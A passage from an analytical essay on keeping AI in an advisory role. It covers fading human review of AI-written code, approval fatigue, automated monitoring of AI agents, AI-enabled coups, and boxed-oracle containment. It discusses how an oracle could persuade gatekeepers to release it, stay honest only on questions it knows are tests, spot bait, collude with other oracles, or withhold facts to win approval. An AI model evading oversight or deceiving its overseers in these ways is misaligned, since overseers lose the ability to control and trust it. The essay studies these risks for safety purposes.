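| Separate decisions | Engineers do nothing |
| Batches | Engineers reject the whole batch |
| Approval by default | Somebody objects before the deadline |
| Standing permission | Somebody foresaw the problem when writing the rule |
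| Review afterwards | Nothing can stop it, though engineers may be able to reverse it |

If 2 percent of proposals are wrong and the engineers approve them in batches of ten, about 18 percent of batches contain at least one error. Refusing such a batch usually means losing nine good proposals along with the bad one. If proposals are instead approved by default unless someone objects, the engineers can no longer stop a plan by doing nothing. Their ability to do so was one of the original reasons to expect an adviser to be safe.

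Standing permission lets software carry out a class of actions, such as opening any gate by up to 10 centimetres, without a human decision on each one. For those actions, the system is now an agent. Ten permitted adjustments can open a gate by a metre, which nobody would have approved in one step.

### What happened to code review

Software companies have already faced this problem. Programmers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes into the product. An AI that writes pull requests is usually an agent, but each request is a proposal that people can refuse.

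*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

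| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end of the period there were 310, and about 99 had none. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were not doing less work, but they couldn't keep up with the increase.

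The reduced review caused no visible harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures do not cover outages, security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain. The human reviews that no longer took place may have been catching few mistakes, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same ones. The study also covers only one company, which gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools.

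Public software projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted. Among "fleet operators", a separate group of contributors whose work was heavily automated, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

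Handing reviews to another AI doesn't necessarily relieve the human reviewers. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. Developers preferred that code authors do more checking before submitting, and that reviewers focus on the most important questions, such as whether a change was a good idea.

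### Approval fatigue

People can also keep the veto but tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve when permission requests are constant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 3 percent of the requests were bad.

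The company's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a separate AI that screens each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

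The humans refused only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but it would have interrupted people throughout the session. All these figures come from a company that sells the agent and wanted to justify fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and far less than an engineer operating a flood barrier.

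Anthropic's users were much more critical when the agent showed them an entire plan, and rejected 39 percent of plans. They probably rejected some because they preferred another approach, rather than because they had detected a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people use a veto more actively on a few substantial choices than on a stream of small ones, which favours the option list.

By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without a permission prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. In August, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans, although it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier handle all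 his coding but personally checks the agent's reviews of his colleagues' work before it sends them.

### Research under human direction

The companies that build these systems also use them for their own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who only supervised would therefore have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

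OpenAI also reported that people still set the research priorities and that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so the humans were evidently doing more than approving results. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure of 3.1 measures how much work the company gives to agents and is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace.

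Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to company figures that Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company said it had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work has its own risks.

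Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Spending one second on each would have required about 1,650 full-time staff. Instead, an automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sent about 50 cases a week to humans, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. People also see the agents' work in their ordinary jobs, but the monitoring system determines which emergencies reach them.

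### Branwen's case against tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of pressure makes advisory AI unstable. He thinks people will choose agents because agents are more useful and because acting helps a system learn. Despite the title, his argument doesn't require any AI to want anything.

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, removing the supervisor doubles its speed, and as the rest of the program gets faster, the supervisor takes up a growing share of the time. At some point, a firm gains by replacing the person with a program that has worse judgement but answers at once. Customers also want results more than advice, as when a driver asks for a route only to reach a destination.

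Branwen adds that supervisors also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, and later people did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. By Branwen's account, around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People did improve on a stronger AI in the wildfire game, but chess suggests that this advantage may disappear as the AI gets better.

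A system that can choose its own observations can learn the same thing from fewer of them. Suppose a floodgate begins to leak at some water level between 0 and 10 metres, and the city wants to know that level to within a centimetre. A system that can set the water level can test the midpoint and keep halving the remaining range, which takes ten tests. A system that has only past records, with levels spread at random, needs about 2,000 readings on average.

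Branwen's larger example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves from a database, which is the kind of learning a tool could do. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, because it could then explore positions no person had reached.

He also offers a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful. It also measures only success at the task and leaves out the damage from mistaken actions, the concern that led people to propose advisers.

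An adviser could do what many of Branwen's examples describe and still output only advice. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and much of his essay concerns programs that choose which data to study or how long to calculate. Training an adviser on rewards, however, could give it a stake in the result. People could also approve the ten floodgate tests, though this would take five hours. The disadvantage is serious only where learning takes thousands of real-world trials.

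Events since then have supported the economic argument better than the learning one. Large language models learned much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. But companies soon turned them into agents, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a reason. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting lines for people to copy, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic concedes that counting lines overstates the gain. The models also improved over the same period.

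Independent figures are smaller. He et al. estimate that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive, measured by pull requests, although output doubled after nine months of use. A firm under competitive pressure would want even that gain, but it is far below the 31-fold advantage in the example because writing code was not the only slow step.

### Turning an adviser into an agent

A company that has an adviser and wants an agent has little work to do. The "master" loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011 would need only a few lines:

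`while (true) { $plan = ask_adviser($situation); execute($plan); }`

The program queries the adviser for an action, carries it out, and queries again. Any customer who can connect the adviser to pumps, bank accounts or a computer can write this loop, not just the developer. A practical version would need safeguards and error handling, but no new planning ability.

An engineer who approves every recommendation does the same job as the `execute` line, but more slowly. While still at the controls, the engineer can stop the pumps when something looks wrong. But the city can argue that removing the engineer would save half an hour per decision and lose nothing, because that is nearly true on an ordinary day.

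An honest adviser might itself recommend that it be given direct control. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong points out that the best plan makes the most effective use of the controller's resources, and the AI is one of the most effective of these. If the flood adviser correctly predicts that pumps would respond thirty minutes sooner under its direct control, plans that connect it to the pumps will score higher. The committee could rule out such plans, as it does plans that exceed the budget, but it would also have to exclude less obvious versions, such as hiring a contractor that uses the same AI to run the pumps.

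An adviser can also become more like an agent without any change to its output. Branwen argues that this has happened to Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that increase use and revenue. So many drivers follow the directions that they change the traffic, and the new traffic data then affects the next directions. The system as a whole therefore acts on the roads and adjusts to the results, even though people still do the driving.

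### What slowness buys

Slow decisions limit the damage from errors that take time to appear. Suppose the adviser proposes a new rule for releasing stored water, but the rule has a flaw that floods basements, and nobody checks them until a day later. By then, an agent that acts once a minute would have applied the rule 1,440 times, while engineers who need 31 minutes per cycle would have applied it 46 times.

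Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose each release saves the city 1,000 if the rule is sound and costs it 200,000 if the rule is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100. Going slowly on the first day means 1,394 fewer releases, so the city gives up about 1.4 million in expected savings but avoids about 2.8 million in expected damage. If the rule proves sound, the city can speed up from the second day. If a release under a flawed rule cost only 50,000, the expected damage avoided would fall to about 0.7 million, and the city would do better to act quickly from the start.

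In 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Branwen uses the case to show that people cannot intervene in time when programs act this fast. He presents it as a result of competition, since a trading firm can't keep many humans in its decision loops and stay profitable, but it is also an example of how much a firm can lose without them.

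Delay also gives the committee time to consult people who know things the adviser doesn't, including the 2,100 residents who would have to move under the buy-out plan. Suppose consultation postpones the barrier by six months. Homes flood about once in twenty years, so the chance of a flood in that period is about 2.5 percent. If a flood costs 200 million, the expected cost of the delay is 5 million. The consultation is worth that if it has even a 1.1 percent chance of stopping the city from wasting 480 million on a barrier that doesn't work.

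The same reasoning fails in the control room, where a surge may arrive before the engineers finish a half-hour discussion. They can hold that discussion months earlier and agree on rules for closing the gates in an emergency. These rules are again a form of standing permission, but the engineers have had time to examine them and test them in simulations. Slow human control therefore does the least harm in decisions about construction, law and long-term policy, where the action takes years and mistakes are hard to reverse.

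### Rules that bind competitors

Unlike the flood committee, most companies have rivals that will take their place if they deliberate for six months. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both keep human review. If only one drops it, that firm earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both drop it, errors reduce their earnings to 8 each. Each firm earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 8. A rule requiring both to keep review would leave each with 10.

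AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, as quoted in Scientific American. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the company's call for a way for developers to verify that others are slowing or pausing too, since a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves.

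Other proposals would restrict what kind of AI companies build rather than how fast they build it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should build powerful tools but postpone systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would enforce this through limits on computing power and strict legal liability for systems that combine all three. Margaryan's argument for keeping AI under human control supports a similar approach. A highly capable flood adviser could fit within such rules because it has little autonomy, and a narrow program that operates the gates by itself could fit because it has little generality.

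Tallinn's loop is a problem for any such rule. If a customer can turn a permitted tool into a forbidden agent with a few lines of code, the rule must cover both what developers build and what users connect it to. Regulators could require providers to watch for automated use of their advisers, but they would have much less control over a model that anyone can download and run privately.

Restricting agents could also make a later breach of the restriction more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, considers a policy of banning agents while promoting language models as planning tools. The planners would keep improving, so whoever eventually broke the ban would immediately have a very capable agent. The post suggests that speeding up research on agents and slowing down the planners might be better. That conclusion depends on the ban eventually failing. If it held for twenty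 years, people would have had the benefits of good advice and twenty more years to work on making agents safe.

Restrictions can redirect effort within a company. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed it to run only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the reduction. If a law restricted agents, companies would probably shift computing power in the same way, some to better advisers and some to systems the law didn't define as agents.

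## What dangers remain when the advice is correct?

Even if the flood adviser is honest and accurate, and the people who consult it take their time and make up their own minds, it can contribute to serious harm. Correct advice helps the adviser's controllers get what they want, whether or not that is good for anyone else, so the outcome depends on who the controllers are. The flood committee answers to the city's voters, but an equally good adviser could serve a saboteur, or a president who does not intend to leave office.

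### Help for people who want to do harm

A forecast of which river wall will fail first helps engineers decide where to reinforce it, but a saboteur could also use the forecast to choose where to dig. Much expert knowledge can be misused in this way. AI companies and governments worry especially about biology, where a chatbot might give an untrained person the kind of help that used to require an expert.

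*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this possibility. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. The chatbots acted only as advisers, since the participants did all the physical work.

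| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Three core tasks, as the researchers assumed in advance | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Three core tasks, as outside forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

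Wrong advice explains part of the poor result. For one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Even with accurate advice, participants would still have needed manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, probably because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also notes that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge.

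Developers sound more worried about newer models in their system cards, which report a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, uses two thresholds. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and "CB-2" concerns new ones. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 the same way on both thresholds. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI rates the biological and chemical risk of GPT-6 Astra as "High", a level below the "Critical" rating it gave the model for hacking.

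The findings of the trial and the system cards can both be right, because the cards cover models about a year newer and partly concern different people. Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is correct and the laboratory work is good, and an adviser raises the chance of a correct plan from 20 to 90 percent. For beginners whose work is good enough 5 percent of the time, the chance of success rises from 1 to 4.5 percent. For a trained team whose work is good enough 80 percent of the time, it rises from 16 to 72 percent. In a trial with 76 beginners in each group, on average about one would succeed without the adviser and three with it. That is too few to show much, even though the same advice would greatly improve the trained team's chances.

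The cards also rely on a different kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude, and graders scored the plans. Such scores show how much knowledge a model supplies, but not whether anyone could carry out the plan. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the verdict may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no third-party check.

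Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and users will both improve. But the trial was easier than a real project in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a whole.

Restricting an AI to advice reduces the danger of misuse most for tasks that software could otherwise complete on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the model could only advise, the attacker would have to carry out each step, which takes time and some competence. The restriction makes less difference in a laboratory, where people do the physical work anyway unless an agent can operate the equipment. Advice is harder to control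 in one respect, because a provider that notices misuse can stop an agent partway through a task but cannot take back an answer that somebody has read.

### A ruler who needs fewer people

Commenters on Karnofsky's 2012 post argued about a mad dictator with a very capable tool AI. One claimed that the tool would be no safer than its user. Another disagreed, arguing that the dictator would still be human, so somebody could assassinate him, and that even a brilliant plan could not unfold faster than its victims could notice and react. A third answered that such an AI would also be good at preventing assassinations, especially since the dictator would need fewer human advisers and managers of doubtful loyalty.

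The reader who had compared the tool to its user conceded that the tool would be somewhat safer than an agent, because somebody could take it away from the dictator. But he was imagining a tool that takes over the world when told to, which would be an agent. A dictator who had only an adviser would still need an army to act on its advice.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* develops the worry about loyalty into a more general argument. It considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to seize power with AI, and thinks this could happen even in established democracies. At present, even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could weaken this dependence:

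- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. This requires agents.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into an AI. An adviser could have them too, but it would then not be honest.
- A few people could have exclusive access to powerful capabilities, including strategic planning. This applies in full to an honest adviser.

Suppose a president who wants to cancel an election needs 30 people to work out the plan and 10 to direct it. If each of the 40 has an independent 5 percent chance of warning the public, the plan stays secret only 13 percent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). If an advisory AI replaces the 30 planners, it stays secret 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If AI agents replace all 40, none of those people are left to warn the public.

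The main counter-argument is that seizing a country takes many more people than planning to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. An AI that only advises does not replace soldiers, so if a large share of them would refuse to close the polling stations, better planning will not make them obey.

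That check is weakened because soldiers can carry out a plan without knowing all of it. Armstrong argued that the individual steps of a complex plan need not reveal its purpose. An accurate adviser could also predict which orders people would obey and propose a route to power that uses only those, though such a route may not exist.

An AI that only advises therefore poses less danger of a seizure of power than AI agents do, but more than if the president had only human advisers. A reader's reply to *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a coup carried out with AI agents also makes it easier for the AI to take power for itself, because whoever seizes power has to trust the agents and has few humans available to keep them under control. A ruler whose AI only advises still has human staff to do that.

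The danger also depends on who else has an adviser. If courts, journalists and opposition parties have equally good ones, they are more likely to anticipate a controller's harmful plan. But wider access also increases the number of people who might misuse the advice.

### Good answers to the wrong question

Controllers with good intentions can also cause harm by asking for the wrong thing. The flood committee asked for the least flood damage. Suppose it measures damage in money and can afford to protect only one of two districts. One has 500 homes worth 800,000 each, and the other has 2,000 homes worth 150,000 each. A flood would destroy a tenth of the homes' value in either district, or 40 million in the first and 30 million in the second. The adviser correctly recommends protecting the richer district, which leaves four times as many homes at risk as it protects.

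Advice is safer than action here because the committee can still correct its request before anyone builds. But it will do so only if the summary includes the number of homes or somebody asks for it.

The restriction does much less to protect people who have no part in the decision. Upstream storage, for instance, would take farmland that may lie outside the city. The farmers have no vote on the committee and may not be able to vote for its members. If the committee knows what the plan would do to them and does not care, it will choose the same plan that an AI agent would have carried out on its orders. The restriction then gives the farmers only some time to object before construction starts and some chance that a contractor or official will take their side.

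### Sensible choices that add up badly

Even controllers who consider everyone they answer to can harm one another. For example, ten towns along one river might each have their own accurate adviser. A wall saves the town that builds it 10 million but pushes water onto the others, costing each of them 1.5 million. Every adviser tells its town to build, because the wall leaves that town 10 million better off whatever the others do. If all ten build, each gains 10 million from its own wall but loses 13.5 million because of the other nine.

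More accurate forecasts would not have helped, since every forecast was correct. The problem was the choice of controller, because a single adviser working for all ten towns together would have recommended against the walls. Replacing the advisers with agents would only have led to the walls being built sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future through choices of this kind, without any AI trying to take power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and listen to them, while one that relies on oil revenue needs its citizens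 less and can more easily ignore them.

If AI does most of the work, governments and companies lose much of their reason to care what people want. Each step toward that point can make sense for the firm or ministry taking it, since those that keep using people fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen even while every AI system does exactly what its users ask. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, those people come to rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

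Most of this argument concerns AI that replaces workers, so a world with only advisers would preserve more human influence. The city would need fewer engineers to draw up flood plans, but it would still need people to build the barrier, who could go on strike. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a scenario in which politicians still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Restricting AI to advice does nothing to prevent this. It might even make the loss of human influence harder to notice than if AI agents ruled openly, because humans would still sign every law.

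Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as the force that drives history and leave out the people who would resist it. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and so describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, so its adoption may split into different paths, reverse or change abruptly. He thinks that expecting very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

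This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and they reply that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The two papers disagree mainly about whether resistance would come early enough and be strong enough, and neither has data that could settle this.

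Jedlička's argument is stronger if AI only advises. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and security forces could stop a protest before it had any effect. An adviser could help a government predict the protest, but the government would still have to send human police, some of whom might agree with the protesters.

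## Which precautions are still needed as advisers become more capable?

Anyone who uses an adviser has to guard against mistakes, steering, overreliance and misuse. Many precautions depend on a person who can judge the adviser's work, so they become less useful as the adviser improves. Others work just as well when nobody understands the advice.

### Four stages of ability

On a given task, an adviser may be worse than the expert who checks it, equally good, better with options that the expert can still check, or better with options that nobody can check. The same system can be at different stages on different tasks. A flood adviser might be worse than the city's engineers at identifying blocked drains, but find cheaper wall designs that they can verify by calculation, and make forecasts of storm surges in 2070 that nobody can verify.

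Suppose the adviser and an engineer each judge whether a design is sound, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the adviser is wrong with probability a and the engineer with probability b, they disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The adviser is wrong and the engineer is right with probability a(1 − b). Dividing this by the probability of disagreement gives the share of disagreements in which the engineer is right, shown in the last column below.

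| Adviser's stage | Adviser wrong | Engineer wrong | They disagree | Engineer right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 10% | 26% | 69% |
| Equal | 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Better, checkable | 2% | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Better, uncheckable | 2% | 50% (a guess) | 50% | 2% |

In the first three rows, the engineer disagrees with 90 percent of the adviser's errors, but the right response to a disagreement changes. When the adviser is weaker than the engineer, the engineer can overrule it. When the two are equal, neither is more likely to be right, so the city needs a further check. When the adviser is better, overruling it would be a mistake about five times in six, but rechecking the disputed 12 percent of designs would still find nearly all of its errors. If the engineer can only guess, a disagreement gives no information about whether the adviser is wrong.

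The city can estimate which stage it has reached by recording disagreements between the adviser and the engineers and who turned out to be right. Twenty resolved cases would usually be enough to tell an adviser that is better than the engineers from one that is worse, but not to tell a worse adviser from one that is only as good as they are.

An adviser's advantage over people can also be greater in argument than in engineering. The chatbots that out-persuaded champion debaters would not have to understand floods better than the city's engineers to talk them out of a sound objection. If the engineers write down their own judgement before any conversation with the adviser, they can go back to it afterwards.

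### Precautions for a boxed oracle

Early work on oracles assumed the hardest case, a machine far more intelligent than the people controlling it and possibly hostile to them. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways of controlling such a machine in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Armstrong summarised the methods in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013).

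Physical containment was meant to stop the oracle from building things or breaking out. Armstrong's version goes as far as a shielded room in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. He preferred crude barriers because an oracle might hack an advanced lock, but an oracle without limbs could not break down a wall. The equivalent for a present-day adviser is to give it no accounts, no network access and no connection to the pumps.

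A boxed oracle could still persuade somebody to let it out. Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI in conversation with people who would earn 10 dollars if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts.

Restricting the oracle's answers was meant to slow this kind of persuasion. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most 1.6 bits per answer, while a probability to three figures conveys about 10. The longer answer may still be safer overall if it avoids enough follow-up questions. Armstrong thought restricting what the oracle learns would achieve less, because people can't tell how much a question gives away. The flood committee's request, for example, reveals its budget and what it thinks voters will tolerate.

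Other precautions were meant to catch an oracle misbehaving. Armstrong suggested asking only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then thoroughly checking perhaps a thousand of the answers. People must choose those answers at random after the oracle has responded, because an oracle that could identify the test questions might be honest only on those. If all thousand are right, the error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, since an oracle with that rate would pass only one time in twenty. But an oracle that lies once in 100,000 answers would pass 99 percent of the time, and the test doesn't limit how much harm that one lie could do.

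Armstrong was less hopeful about bait, such as extra computing power that the oracle could take but has been ordered not to. He considered bait important for testing a system during development but nearly useless against one smarter than its testers, because it would recognise the trap.

Asking several oracles the same question, while preventing them from communicating, was meant to make lying difficult. If three oracles each chose from the same 20 equally plausible false figures, all three would pick the same one only once in 400 tries. This protection disappears if the oracles share a bias toward one falsehood.

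Controlling an oracle's motives could replace all these methods if it worked completely. According to Armstrong, it is easier to train an AI to behave safely through rewards than to write down exactly what it should want, but much harder to confirm what the trained system has learned. Counterfactual oracles and Scientist AI are later attempts to solve this problem.

### Bostrom's assessment of oracles and tools

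According to a reader's notes, *From Superinelligence*, Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* (2014) that containment methods apply fully to oracles, and that people can use an untrustworthy oracle by asking for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. He also warned that an oracle could give its operator decisive power and that it offers only limited protection against foolish use.

Bostrom considered letting more active systems preview their actions. In *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that a preview would help if the system was unknowingly wrong about people's values. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the system has to choose which details to mention, and it would have no reason to mention the one that people would object to. An option list has the same weakness. If the adviser doesn't know that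 anyone cares about the old town's view of the river, its summary of the wall plan may leave the view out.

Bostrom was more sceptical of tools, which he defined as systems not designed to pursue goals. He thought that a sufficiently powerful internal search might behave like an agent, but one built without the usual safeguards. Designing a safe agent from the start might then be wiser.

Readers discussing this chapter in *Superintelligence 16* objected that a system which does nothing until somebody asks is still safer, and that several partial protections can together provide safety. One proposed setting a strict energy budget for each question and keeping a record of the computation. People would demand random parts of the record, so the system could not know in advance which steps to fake. Another replied that harder questions would require more legitimate computation, which would give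 the system more places to hide deception and people more to inspect. Neither precaution requires anyone to understand the final answer, but reading the record requires understanding how the system works.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The 2012 methods focus on the machine, but in the experiments on human judgement, much of the damage came from how people used the advice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't sway them. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this alongside two other designs, one that made people wait for the AI's answer and one that showed it only on request. As a group, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations than showing them the AI's answer with an explanation did. But people gave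 the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this error, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

The main drawback is delay. If an engineer needs two days to assess each of four flood plans, deciding first adds eight working days. That matters little for a barrier that takes ten years to build, but it would be unacceptable in a control room during a storm.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos later built a system that adjusts how much help it gives. According to Harvard's engineering school, the adjustment depends on the person's skill, how much they enjoy analysis and the AI's confidence. The system may show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one version to promote accurate decisions and another to promote learning over time.

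In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. Those who used the version trained for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In many cases they also did better than both people alone and the AI alone. The announcement gives no figure for the improvement.

Training such a system requires many decisions with known answers, which a city choosing a flood barrier doesn't have. The training also teaches the system how each person reacts to what it shows them. This is useful when the system is rewarded for correct decisions on test cases. If it were rewarded for approval instead, it could learn which facts to withhold to make people agree, much as the chatbots studied by Williams and colleagues learned to target susceptible users.

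### Testing attention with planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to monitor reviewers. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Frequent planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

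For the flood committee, a trusted official could falsify the rainfall figure behind one plan in ten, keep a sealed record of the change, and reveal it before anyone acts on the plan. The city would need many of these tests to tell whether reviewers were getting worse. Reviewers who normally catch 80 percent of planted errors will catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight by chance. If they caught only 30 out of 50, they would almost certainly have got worse.

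Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. They also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who don't ask more questions when the stakes rise. They would check whether the style of the AI's output changes as reviewers tire.

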